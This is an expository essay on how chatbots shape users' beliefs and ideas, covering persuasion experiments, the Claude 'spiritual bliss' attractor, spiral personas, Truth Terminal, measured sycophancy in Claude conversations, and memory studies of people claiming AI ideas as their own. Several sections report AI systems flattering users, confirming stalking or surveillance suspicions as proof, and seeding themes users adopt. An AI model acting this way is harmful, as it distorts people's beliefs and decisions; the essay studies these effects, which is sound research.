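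Weaker connectivity during assisted writing is not very informative by itself, because taking most of an essay from a chatbot is a different and easier task, and we would expect brain activity to differ. Former ChatGPT users also remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, which is more relevant. But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 participants remained for that last session. With so few people, a handful who were tired or found the topic dull could change the result. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the findings could be interpreted more conservatively.

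Participants who had used ChatGPT in earlier sessions had also had less practice writing these essays unaided than those who never had it. They might have been less engaged because they were less used to the task, an ordinary effect that would probably be reversible. To show a more lasting effect, researchers would need to let former ChatGPT users practise alone for a while and then test whether they catch up.

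People lose practice only if they let the model do the thinking. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting a model's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a typical puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

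Shaw and Nave treat AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it as influential in today's decision making as the other two. Puzzles are a rather narrow basis for that claim. A puzzle has one right answer, so relying on a system that is usually right can be sensible, whereas people brainstorming want many different answers. Cognitive surrender also describes what people do while they have the model, so finding out whether they think less well afterwards requires a separate test.

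A 2026 analysis cited in *PAUSE* provides some larger-scale evidence of lost practice. It covered 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time studying the kinds of problems that AI could easily answer, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. Study time was not randomly assigned, and other things changed over those years, but the pattern is what we would expect if students were skipping practice. Remembering schoolwork is also quite different from brainstorming uses for a shoe.

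Evidence that AI help can improve later work also comes from education. Zhi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a language model's explanations helped students most on a later maths test when they had first tried the practice problems themselves. An explanation can teach a method for solving the next problem, whereas a finished list of uses for a tyre only gives examples of good answers. Timing may matter too. In Kumar and colleagues' creativity experiments, the model's help appeared five seconds after each task began, before most people could have made a serious attempt themselves.

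## Long conversations in which people take up a model's beliefs and themes

Unlike a single suggestion or draft, which a person accepts or rejects once, a conversation with a chatbot can run to dozens or even hundreds of exchanges. Someone who would reject a surprising claim at first sight may come to accept it through a series of small steps that each seem reasonable.

### What a conversation adds

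Suppose an office worker tells a chatbot that two colleagues stopped talking when she walked into the kitchen. The chatbot replies sympathetically and asks whether this is part of a pattern. She had not thought of it as one, but now she remembers a meeting she wasn't invited to. The chatbot's next reply treats the two events as connected. After ten such exchanges, they have worked out a theory about the office that was in neither of their first messages. The chatbot was the first to suggest that the events she described formed a pattern.

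This is partly because once the word "pattern" is in the conversation, later replies tend to build on it, whether or not anyone has checked that the pattern is real. Some chatbots also carry information from one conversation to the next, so the theory can come up again in later conversations.

The chatbot can also ask why a person believes a conspiracy theory and respond to those reasons, whereas a journalist arguing against the theory in a newspaper has to guess which evidence convinced readers.

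Finally, the person and the model build on each other's contributions. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed added their own experiences to suggested sentences. In a chat, the model then replies to the personalized version and may develop it further. By the end, much of the evidence for the model's idea has come from the person's own life, which probably makes the idea more convincing.

### How long persuasion lasts

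Researchers measured the opinion shifts from biased inline suggestions only at the end of the session. Experiments on persuasion by chat have followed people for longer.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known experiment of this kind. Believers in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence against the version they had described, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic. The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect remained two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered also fell.

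*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the analysis code screened participants by different rules from those in the paper, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments.

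In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Only the first included follow-up surveys, at ten days and two months, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes from the smaller sample. The immediate effect has more support. *Just the facts* reports an experiment in which 1,297 people had one of eight versions of the debunking conversation, and the effect held up in most versions. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, a team that includes all three original researchers, found that belief in those theories fell too.

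Political opinions seem to shift back more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the UK discussed a political issue with a model that researchers had told to argue for a particular position. These conversations were more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that even less of the AI's effect lasted. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 14% of it remained. The share that remained for human persuaders was no larger, so the fading has little to do with the persuader being a machine. In another experiment in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to donate to charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect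 on a new decision about donating.

The three papers differ in their topics, models and delays, so the percentages don't describe a single rate of forgetting. They may differ partly because someone who learns a specific fact against a conspiracy theory can still use it two months later, while people with opinions about tax or immigration keep hearing new arguments from news and friends. The conspiracy experiment also led people to give up an idea, and may have left them with only doubt in its place.

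These conversations were also short. Those in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* were limited to ten turns and averaged nine minutes. Talking to a chatbot every evening might renew the effect before it fades, or people might get used to the chatbot's arguments and stop being persuaded by them.

### Two models left to talk

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the position and the model supplied arguments for it. A model's output can also drift towards themes that nobody chose. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing and safety, describes what happened when Anthropic, Claude's developer, left two copies of the model to talk to each other. It has a section on the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points.

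Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) quotes the system card's statement that the drift towards consciousness and mystical themes "emerged without intentional training for such behaviours". *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* reports the drift in close to 100% of open-ended conversations between two copies of the model. In its sample, the copies thank each other, exchange "Namaste" and end with stage directions for silence. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, the interviewer compares the result to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism and describes it as a kind of feedback loop.

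No person was steering these conversations towards spirituality, so a model can't simply be repeating what its user says. The themes come from human mystical writing, but someone who came across them in a chat would still be getting them from the machine.

The drift could start from a slight tendency. If each copy agrees warmly with the other and goes a little further, a passing mention of gratitude can become a celebration of cosmic unity after thirty turns. The copies would be flattering each other much as a model flatters a user. This escalation explains why the conversations become so intense, but not why they become spiritual rather than, say, political. That direction must come from the model or from any opening instruction the researchers gave it.

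Most people are unlikely to encounter anything like this, because someone with a tax question, for example, will keep bringing the conversation back to tax. Anthropic did, however, report seeing the tendency in other Claude models and outside these experiments. A conversation has more room to drift when the person has no particular task and likes where it is going.

### The spiral texts

In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an account of people who appeared to have taken up their chatbot's beliefs and themes. Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and found a recurring sequence. Users announced that they had "awakened" their chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o, and then posted long texts in which the chatbot, under a name of its own, declared itself conscious. Their earlier interests disappeared from their posts, which filled with spirals,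 "recursion", alchemical symbols and demands for AI rights. Some users set up websites or forums for the texts. Lopez called the chatbot characters "spiral personas".

Lopez thinks the main themes came from the models and, in most cases, arose separately. People with very different backgrounds ended up writing about the same odd subjects, and some were upset to find that strangers had published what they thought were their own discoveries. The timing also suggests that the models were the source. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, just after an update to ChatGPT on March 27. So many people are unlikely to have independently become interested in spirals that week unless the software had changed. Users also attributed the rise to a second update on April 10, which let ChatGPT remember past chats, but the rise had begun before then.

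But the users were less isolated from each other than this suggests. In the few full transcripts that Lopez found, the person had often started by pasting in a "seed", a prompt that users shared because it was supposed to awaken a chatbot. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later model, GPT-5, and about half produced a similar persona. A person who starts with a seed has got the theme from another user, even if a chatbot helped write the seed. The personas also reflected their users' views to some extent. A few argued against the spiral ideas, and Lopez judged that these personas were mirroring users who disliked those ideas.

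Lopez's method cannot show how common any of this was, because people who saw a reply about spirals and changed the subject had no reason to post about it. Interest in mysticism and heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis were among the strongest predictors that Lopez noticed. Such people may be easier to influence, or they may bring up the themes themselves.

A commenter on the post objected that comparing the personas to parasites leaves out what the users believe. The commenter argued that if someone is convinced a conscious being is trapped in a chatbot, posting its messages is an ordinary attempt to help. Lopez replied that most users did take the ideas at least somewhat seriously, but thought the chatbots had also encouraged them to overestimate their own importance. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that the parasite comparison had so far mostly been used to describe the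 cases, and asks what it would predict.

The objection matters for measuring influence. A Reddit post full of spirals is evidence of uptake. Believing that the chatbot is conscious would be endorsement, but Lopez had to infer that belief from what people posted. Many posts are weak evidence even of uptake, because the chatbot wrote most of the words.

### Sycophancy as the rival explanation

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. If the person in the earlier example asks, "They're trying to push me out, aren't they?", a sycophantic model might reply that they are right to trust their instincts. The person ends up more convinced of something they suggested themselves, and to an observer this stronger belief looks much like a reversal of influence.

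People's ratings help to train chatbots, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the consequences in 7,200 real conversations with Claude that had a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality. The most common cause was sycophantic validation, in which Claude confirmed what the person already believed. The second most common was false precision, such as a confident figure for something nobody could know. Claude rarely made up facts outright.

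The users in these conversations mostly played an active part, asking for confirmation, receiving it and building on it. In most groups of conversations, the distortion grew as the chat went on. In one group, users moved from a first suspicion to elaborate accounts of organised stalking, while Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, using phrases such as "smoking gun".

People also seem to like these conversations. Rated conversations with a potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse. When the researchers tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the proportion of problematic ones. The test used 360 artificial prompts written to provoke such answers, so it is weak evidence about ordinary chats.

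Sycophancy is a good explanation for why someone becomes surer of a suspicion, but it doesn't easily explain why strangers would arrive at the same alchemical symbols. Many conversations probably involve both sycophancy and ideas the model introduces. If a user suspects one colleague and the model adds that several are coordinating, the model has introduced a new claim. Whether the model originated an idea therefore has to be determined separately for each claim.

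### What to look for in a transcript

A full record of a conversation allows several checks:

| What to check | The model probably originated the claim | The model probably amplified the person's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who stated it first | The model, before the person had hinted at it | The person, possibly inside a question |
| The rest of the input | No instruction, stored memory or pasted text contains it | A seed prompt, custom instruction or earlier chat contains it |
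| Selection | The person kept the first reply | The person generated several replies and chose this one |
| New replies from the same point | The claim keeps appearing, even when the person's stated view changes | The claim changes with the person's stated view |

When a user raises an idea in a question and the model agrees, it is easy to mistake where the idea came from. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked whether a partner's behaviour was manipulation. Claude answered that the partner was manipulative, but the users had introduced that label themselves.

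The last check is the most informative because it is an experiment rather than an argument about wording. Researchers can take the conversation up to the turn before the claim appeared, generate a hundred new replies, and count how many contain it. They can then edit the person's earlier messages to be neutral or sceptical and repeat the test. If the claim appears in 60 replies both times, it doesn't depend on the person's view, but if the count falls from 60 to 2, the person's messages probably led the model to make the claim.

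No transcript can show what was in someone's mind before the chat, even one that marks who wrote each sentence, as K Allado-McDowell's book *Pharmako-AI* does. In 2020 Allado-McDowell, a writer who worked in AI research, typed a diary entry into GPT-3 and spent two weeks writing with it. Allado-McDowell explained the rules in a conversation that DoubleBlind published. The writer would write a passage, use it as a prompt, pick the best of GPT-3's replies, and leave both the passage and the reply unedited. The book prints the human's words in bold and the model's in regular type.

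GPT-3 produced the image of a hand axe, judging by the typography of the book it wrote with K Allado-McDowell. But in HOLO's *K Allado-McDowell on the Surprises of Co-Writing a Book with AI*, Allado-McDowell says that the hand axe had for years been their private symbol of how technology influences human thinking. GPT-3 seemed to be picking up ideas that Allado-McDowell had put into the prompts "subconsciously". The model may have followed hints in the prompts, or a hand axe may just be a likely thing to mention in a passage about early technology. Allado-McDowell also chose among replies and may have been drawn to the one with the familiar image.

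Allado-McDowell's later book, *Amor Cringe*, instead mixes the two voices without marking them. Asked in *K Allado-McDowell in conversation with Dawn Chan* which parts were the model's, the author answered, "I intentionally lost track of that myself." Most people who write with a chatbot lose track unintentionally, which makes even the first check in the table impossible.

### Applying the checks to Truth Terminal

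Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher in New Zealand, created Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own account on X. The chatbot's best-known theme is a joke religion based on Goatse, an obscene image that pranksters have tricked people into viewing since 1999. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) reports that the account had nearly 250,000 followers by October 2025 and that a cryptocurrency named after the religion was at one point worth more than $1 billion.

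Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* cites a post in which Ayrey says that two copies of Claude invented the religion in the Infinite Backrooms, his experiment in letting chatbots talk to each other endlessly. The image was old, but treating it as a divine revelation seems to have been new.

The rest of the input makes this less clear. Walker reports that one of these conversations produced the founding text, "helped by Ayrey's goading". Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* adds that in April 2024 Ayrey published a mock research paper on the religion, written with Claude, and then trained Truth Terminal on the paper and the chatbots' conversations. The account went live in June and first mentioned Goatse in July. Those posts therefore repeated a theme that Ayrey had already encouraged, written about and put into the training data.

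Ayrey also chooses what Truth Terminal posts. It cannot post without him, and he selects from several possible replies, though he says he tries to pick the one that best represents the AI's intent. He once came close to running the last check in the table. In October 2024 an anonymous account replied to Truth Terminal with a link to the new cryptocurrency, and Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed the coin. He told Walker that it did so in "basically" all of the replies he looked at. The endorsement therefore didn't depend on which reply he picked, but it may have depended on his having trained the model on the religion that the coin was named after.

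The evidence suggests that Ayrey and the models created the theme together and that it was then amplified. A complete log of the original conversation, with new replies generated from the point before he goaded the models, might separate his contribution from theirs. Most followers met the theme in posts they had done nothing to prompt, so they got it from the account, which combines a model and a human editor, although the coin was a human's idea.

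It is less clear what the followers believed. People buy joke cryptocurrencies because they expect the price to rise, and one AI founder, Fabian Stelzer, told Walker that the interest was like "an audience wanting to suspend their disbelief". Ayrey himself shows the clearest sign of lasting influence. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he says that the model, through its humour, "persuaded me" to act on its behalf. He has since set up an organisation to hold its assets until the law lets AI systems own property. He also warns in the interview that people who talk to chatbots don't realise they are speaking to "a mirror of sorts". This model was trained on his own chats, so it mirrors him unusually closely.

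### How often it happens

Truth Terminal and the spiral texts are case reports. They show that a theme can pass from a model to people and suggest how, but no one has counted the similar conversations in which this did not happen.

Sharma and colleagues mention reports that link long conversations with chatbots to delusional beliefs and later harm, and Lopez considered psychosis the exception among users of spiral personas. A Reddit history isn't enough to diagnose psychosis or attribute it to a chatbot. A clinician would need to examine the person to make a diagnosis. To attribute the illness to the chatbot, the clinician would also need to know whether the symptoms began before the conversations, since someone who is already becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more.

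Sharma and colleagues, a team of four, two of them from Anthropic, provide the best measured frequencies. They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. One model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model then grouped similar conversations and summarized them, so the researchers saw descriptions with illustrative phrases instead of users' exact words.

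The ratings cover three kinds of *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to harm. *Reality distortion* is the potential to give someone false beliefs. *Value judgement distortion* arises when people leave moral judgements to the model, for example by asking whether they are a good person. *Action distortion* arises when they let the model make personal decisions or write personal messages, such as a text to a partner. The researchers separately looked for *actualised* disempowerment, meaning signs in the conversation that the person had adopted a false belief or regretted what they had done.

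Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for value judgement distortion and action distortion was rarer. Actualised reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and actualised action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). The researchers found no actualised value judgement distortion, which would be hard to detect unless someone came back to complain.

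Rates differed widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and below 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. Signs of actual harm were more common among people who treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it.

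The actualised cases are the closest to endorsement. In one group of about 50, people came to believe in surveillance plots, frauds or a romantic interest's hidden feelings, and some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In another group, people used Claude's words without fully accepting them as their own. They sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

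Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actualised harm are probably too low, because people can act on bad advice without mentioning it later. But errors in the model's ratings could make the figures too high. Over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of human ratings. That is good agreement for most purposes, but if only one conversation in a thousand is severe, rating even a small share of "moderate" conversations one level too high could greatly inflate the number counted as severe. The model also had to judge from the conversation alone whether a belief was false, so it may have misjudged some true beliefs, such as a person's belief that an ex-partner was following them.

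The problem may be growing. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talk about can't fully explain the increase. But the people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

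None of these percentages measures how often beliefs originate with the machine. A conversation counts as severe reality distortion whether Claude confirms a plot the user described or makes up a fact the user had never heard, and confirmation seems to be far more common. The figures also apply only to Claude, and other chatbots may agree with their users more or less readily. Because the researchers analysed each conversation separately, they couldn't tell whether someone who adopted a belief during one chat still held it in the next.

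## How people come to remember and claim the model's ideas as their own

People often remember something without remembering where they got it. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* gives the example of someone who remembers enjoying a dish but also needs to recall which restaurant served it. Psychologists generally find that the source is harder to remember than the thing itself. If someone forgets that an idea came from a chatbot, they could go on using it and believe they thought of it themselves.

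### How people infer where an idea came from

The main explanation for such mistakes is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay described in *Source Monitoring* (1993). People infer where a memory came from based on what it contains, because memories don't directly record their source. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but has no images of it, and so may conclude that it was on the radio rather than television.

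Memories of one's own thinking usually contain more traces of mental work and fewer sights and sounds than memories of outside events, according to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*. A memory of working something out therefore suggests that the idea was one's own. People also consider which source is plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* describes someone who decides that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people mistake ease of reading for a sign that they produced a text themselves, and language models write text that is easy to read.

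A month later, the writer who accepted a suggested sentence about loneliness and added a story about a friend may remember choosing which details to include and worrying about the friend's privacy. The suggestion was on screen for a few seconds and looked like the rest of the document, so it left much less to remember. The writer could easily conclude from these memories that the whole paragraph was their own idea.

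### Improving other people's ideas

*Unconscious plagiarism*, or cryptomnesia, means claiming someone else's idea as one's own without realizing it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, tested whether people are more likely to do this with ideas they have improved. Groups of four students took turns suggesting unusual uses for everyday objects such as a brick. Right afterwards, each student wrote three improvements to some of the group's ideas, imagined others and rated how easy they were to picture, and did nothing further with the rest. A week later, the researchers asked the students to write down only the ideas they had suggested themselves, and not to guess.

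In the first of two experiments, 27 students wrongly claimed as their own an average of about 1.4 of other people's ideas that they had improved to suit their own lives, compared with 0.5 that they had imagined and 0.3 that they had not returned to. They also correctly recalled an average of about 2.4 of their own ideas that they had improved in this way, so more than a third of the improved ideas they wrote down as theirs had come from someone else.

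Students may claim ideas they have improved because thinking of an improvement is much like thinking of an idea. A student who remembers deciding what colour to paint a brick doorstop could mistake this for a memory of inventing the doorstop. Improving an idea may also make it personal, as when the student pictures the doorstop in their own home, but this seems to matter less. Students claimed ideas just as often when they had improved them for an older adult.

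Familiarity alone doesn't explain why people claim others' ideas as their own. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005) found that imagining ideas helped people recall their own ideas as much as improving them did, but only improving ideas led people to claim more of others' ideas. The pattern was the same when the researchers offered people money to avoid plagiarism, so the false claims were probably not due to carelessness. Perfect and Stark report that in another of their experiments, improving ideas twice produced up to 13 times as many false claims as leaving them alone.

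Adapting a suggested sentence to their own voice may make it harder for writers to remember where the sentence came from.

### A memory test one week after using a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues tested this with 184 adults in Britain and the United States, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each person worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and entered five ideas per problem, each as a few keywords. They worked alone on half the problems and with a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini on the other half. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, using the chatbot for half of them. An idea and its sentence therefore came from the same source in some cases and from different sources in others.

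About a week later, the researchers showed people their 40 sentences and 20 they had never seen, all without the keywords. For each sentence they remembered working on, people said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, then answered the same question about writing the sentence. Most people did not expect the test, and only 18 had guessed that the study was about remembering their earlier work.

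The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates for the sentences people remembered working on:

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Credited the idea to themselves | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 62.3% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 20.7% | 89.2% |

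One participant took the idea of "resilient infrastructure" for coping with extreme weather from the chatbot, then wrote a sentence unaided about buildings and roads that can withstand floods and heatwaves. People credited the idea to themselves for about 62% of remembered items like this one and to working with AI for 38%, so they were right less often than if they had guessed at random.

People can score below 50% and still remember something about the source. When they had written the sentence alone, they said "with AI" for 38% of the ideas that had come from the chatbot, compared with 8% of the ideas they had thought of alone.

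Whether people had used AI to write the sentence mattered about as much as whether the idea had come from AI. People credited 38% of the AI's ideas to AI when they had written the sentence themselves, and 79% when they had used AI to write it. For their own ideas, the figures were 8% and 36%. As a result, they claimed 62% of the AI's ideas that they had written up themselves, almost the same as the 64% they claimed of their own ideas that they had written up with AI.

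A likely explanation is that people inferred the source of the idea from the sentence in front of them. Over half said that writing style, such as tone or length, had helped them decide, so the result depends partly on the test. If the researchers had shown the words "resilient infrastructure", more people might have remembered pasting them. But someone rereading an old report is in much the same position, because they see the finished text and not the suggestion behind it.

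When people had used the chatbot for the idea but not the sentence, they rated their confidence in the idea's source at an average of 80 out of 100. People who were wrong about the source were about as confident as those who were right.

The experiment had no group that worked with a human partner, so it can't show whether people have more trouble remembering which ideas came from a chatbot than which came from a colleague. People also switched between working alone and with the chatbot many times in about 75 minutes, which would make it hard to remember which ideas came from which. Someone who uses a chatbot for a single report might remember its contribution better after a week, though perhaps not after a year.

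### What counted as an idea "with AI"

In the chatbot condition, people had to paste their ideas from the chat and could then edit them only by deleting words. All the words they submitted came from the model, but the ideas may have started with the person. Someone could have typed a half-formed idea into the chat, asked for a better phrase and pasted the answer. If that person later said "on my own", they were wrong by the researchers' definition, even though the idea was partly theirs.

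Some of the 62 ideas may therefore have been wholly or partly the person's own. People probably claimed fewer than 62 ideas that came from the machine, though the experiment can't show how many fewer. The brick experiments avoid this problem because the researchers knew which student had suggested each idea.

### Separating memory from guessing

People who have forgotten a source can still guess it correctly. To estimate how often this happened, Zindulka and colleagues used a *multinomial processing tree*, a model that divides each answer into steps and calculates the probability of each step from the pattern of answers.

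According to the model, people who look at 100 of their own sentences recognise about 86. They remember the source of the idea for 39% of those, or about 34. For the other 52 or so, they guess, saying "with AI" 43% of the time and "on my own" 57%. They remember the source of the sentence more often, at 62%, and when they guess about it, they lean towards the AI. The difference makes sense because only the sentence was on screen.

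These figures are averages over all four combinations, so they don't show how many of the 62 claimed ideas were honest guesses and how many were false memories. Going by the averages, people should be right about roughly 65% of the chatbot's ideas: the 39% they remember, plus 43% of the remaining 61%. But when people had written the sentence themselves, they were right about only 37.7%. That is lower than the 43% they would have got by remembering nothing and guessing at the average rate, so they must have leaned more strongly than average towards crediting themselves.

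In the model, every answer not based on a true memory counts as a guess. Someone who had no idea and picked "on my own" is counted the same as someone who clearly but falsely remembered coming up with the idea of resilient infrastructure. The high confidence ratings suggest that many people did not feel they were guessing.

### People who know and don't say

People can fail to credit a model for reasons other than forgetting. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) studied people who had just seen the AI produce a text. In July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, they asked 30 people to produce four postcards each from New York and upload them to a website. Each person wrote one postcard, edited one written by GPT-3, chose one from three written by GPT-3, and was given a finished one from GPT-3. The upload form had an "author" field where they could type anything.

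People generally felt that the AI postcards belonged more to the AI than to them. But for each way of using the AI, only six or seven of the 30 named it as an author or co-author. Draxler and colleagues called this the *AI ghostwriter effect*. The effect was the same whether they had trained the model on a person's own writing or only told the person they had.

In a second study, 96 people received texts that they believed came from either an AI or a human ghostwriter. The gap between who people thought owned a text and who they named as its author was larger when they believed the ghostwriter was human, so the effect is not specific to AI. The postcard format may also have contributed to the gap, because the name on a postcard normally identifies the sender and few people would expect a note about who helped with the wording.

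Participants also gave reasons for not wanting to disclose their use of AI. One called AI "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say", and another thought people would be offended by the lack of effort. Of the 30 participants, 17 thought that labelling AI-assisted texts should not be mandatory.

The ghostwriter effect and the memory gap both produce texts that don't mention AI, but they require different remedies. A strict disclosure rule might persuade someone who remembers the AI's contribution to disclose it, but it wouldn't affect someone who sincerely believes they have nothing to disclose.

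### Why effort makes work feel like one's own

*Psychological ownership* is the feeling that something is one's own, and people tend to feel it more strongly when they contribute more to a text. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, asked 31 people for stories of 150 to 200 words. When GPT-3.5 wrote the story, ownership averaged 1.80 out of 7 with a three-word prompt, 3.90 with a prompt of at least 50 words, and 4.57 with one of at least 150. Stories people wrote entirely themselves averaged 6.29.

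A 150-word prompt is about as long as the story, and people found writing one about as mentally demanding as writing the story. They still felt much less ownership of the story than when they wrote it themselves, so writing the final wording seems to matter as well as the effort. Joshi and Vogel designed a button that people have to hold down longer if their prompt is short, and it led them to write longer prompts.

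This button is an example of *design friction*, an obstacle designers deliberately add to make people more involved. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared six kinds of friction with an ordinary chatbot. Each of their 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs, one with each kind, one with the ordinary chatbot and one alone. One version of the chatbot only asked questions. Another showed its answer for only 15 seconds at a time, and a third showed its answer only while the person held down four keys.

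All six modified chatbots increased people's sense of ownership over their writing, compared with the ordinary one. Ownership averaged 2.0 out of 5 with the ordinary chatbot, 3.0 when people had to hold down keys, 4.25 when the chatbot only asked questions and 4.7 when people wrote alone. The questions also helped people remember what they wrote. They later recalled about 78% of it, compared with 38% with the ordinary chatbot and 88% when they wrote alone. But all six versions took longer on average than writing alone, and some people found ways around the obstacles. When one version required prompts of at least 20 words, a participant added strings of repeated letters to reach the minimum.

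Chen and Gero tested whether people remembered their text but not whether they remembered where its ideas came from, and the two could easily differ. When a chatbot only asks questions, most of the ideas in the answers are the person's own, so a stronger feeling of ownership is justified. A timer or a hidden answer makes people read the model's ideas and write them out in their own words, which is close to the combination in which people claimed 62% of the chatbot's ideas. This kind of friction could make people feel more ownership while making it harder for them to remember the source. Researchers could check this by adding a source memory test a week later.

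People can feel that work is theirs even when they didn't do all of it themselves. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one recent task with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. Only 42% said they could definitely have done the first task without AI, compared with 63% for the second. Two people who had ideas for illustrated books but could not draw felt strong ownership of the results. People felt little ownership when they had only approved the AI's work. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one said. The survey had 52 complete responses, mostly from highly educated people who use AI heavily, so the reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages.

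### Accepting a goal and acting on it

Whether an idea feels like one's own may affect what people do with it. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) studied this with personal goals, which have little value unless people act on them. Around New Year, 470 adults in the United States wrote reflections on their past year. Some, chosen at random, then wrote three goals based on their reflection. The others retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from theirs.

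The model's goals were more specific and measurable than the ones people wrote themselves, averaging 4.69 out of 5 on a standard checklist for well-formed goals, compared with 3.70. But people felt much less ownership of the model's goals (4.19 out of 7, compared with 6.22 for their own) and less commitment to them. In a follow-up survey of 332 people two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two, compared with 46.6% of those who had received the model's. People also remembered their own goals more accurately.

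The difference in action is large, though it is based on people's own reports, and its cause is less certain. Chi and colleagues calculate that differences in ownership explain most of the loss of commitment, but they did not vary ownership separately from the goals themselves. The model may have chosen goals that people cared about less. Someone who doesn't want to learn Spanish, for example, probably won't feel that the goal is theirs or study for it. When asked whether a goal reflected what they truly wanted, people rated the model's goals 4.92 out of 7 and their own 6.30.

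These people had not freely accepted the goals either, since the researchers assigned them. The result is a reason for caution about treating uptake as evidence of lasting influence, because a person can copy an idea into a document under their own name and then not act on it.

People did not feel more ownership of the model's goals as time passed. Average ownership was 4.19 at the start and 4.23 among those who returned two weeks later. This is consistent with the memory experiment, because retyping a goal doesn't involve the elaboration that leads people to claim ideas as their own. A more direct comparison would have people rewrite the model's goals in their own words and then, weeks later, say whose idea each goal had been.

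### Authorship by origin and by endorsement

On one view, an idea belongs to the person who thought of it, so someone who writes up a chatbot's idea is not its author, even if they now consider it their own. In 1759 the English poet Edward Young contrasted original writing, which grows out of the writer's own genius, with imitation, which uses other people's materials. Chen and Gero found a similar standard among people who write with AI. When asked what ownership meant, 14 of their 24 participants mentioned having supplied the ideas or positions themselves.

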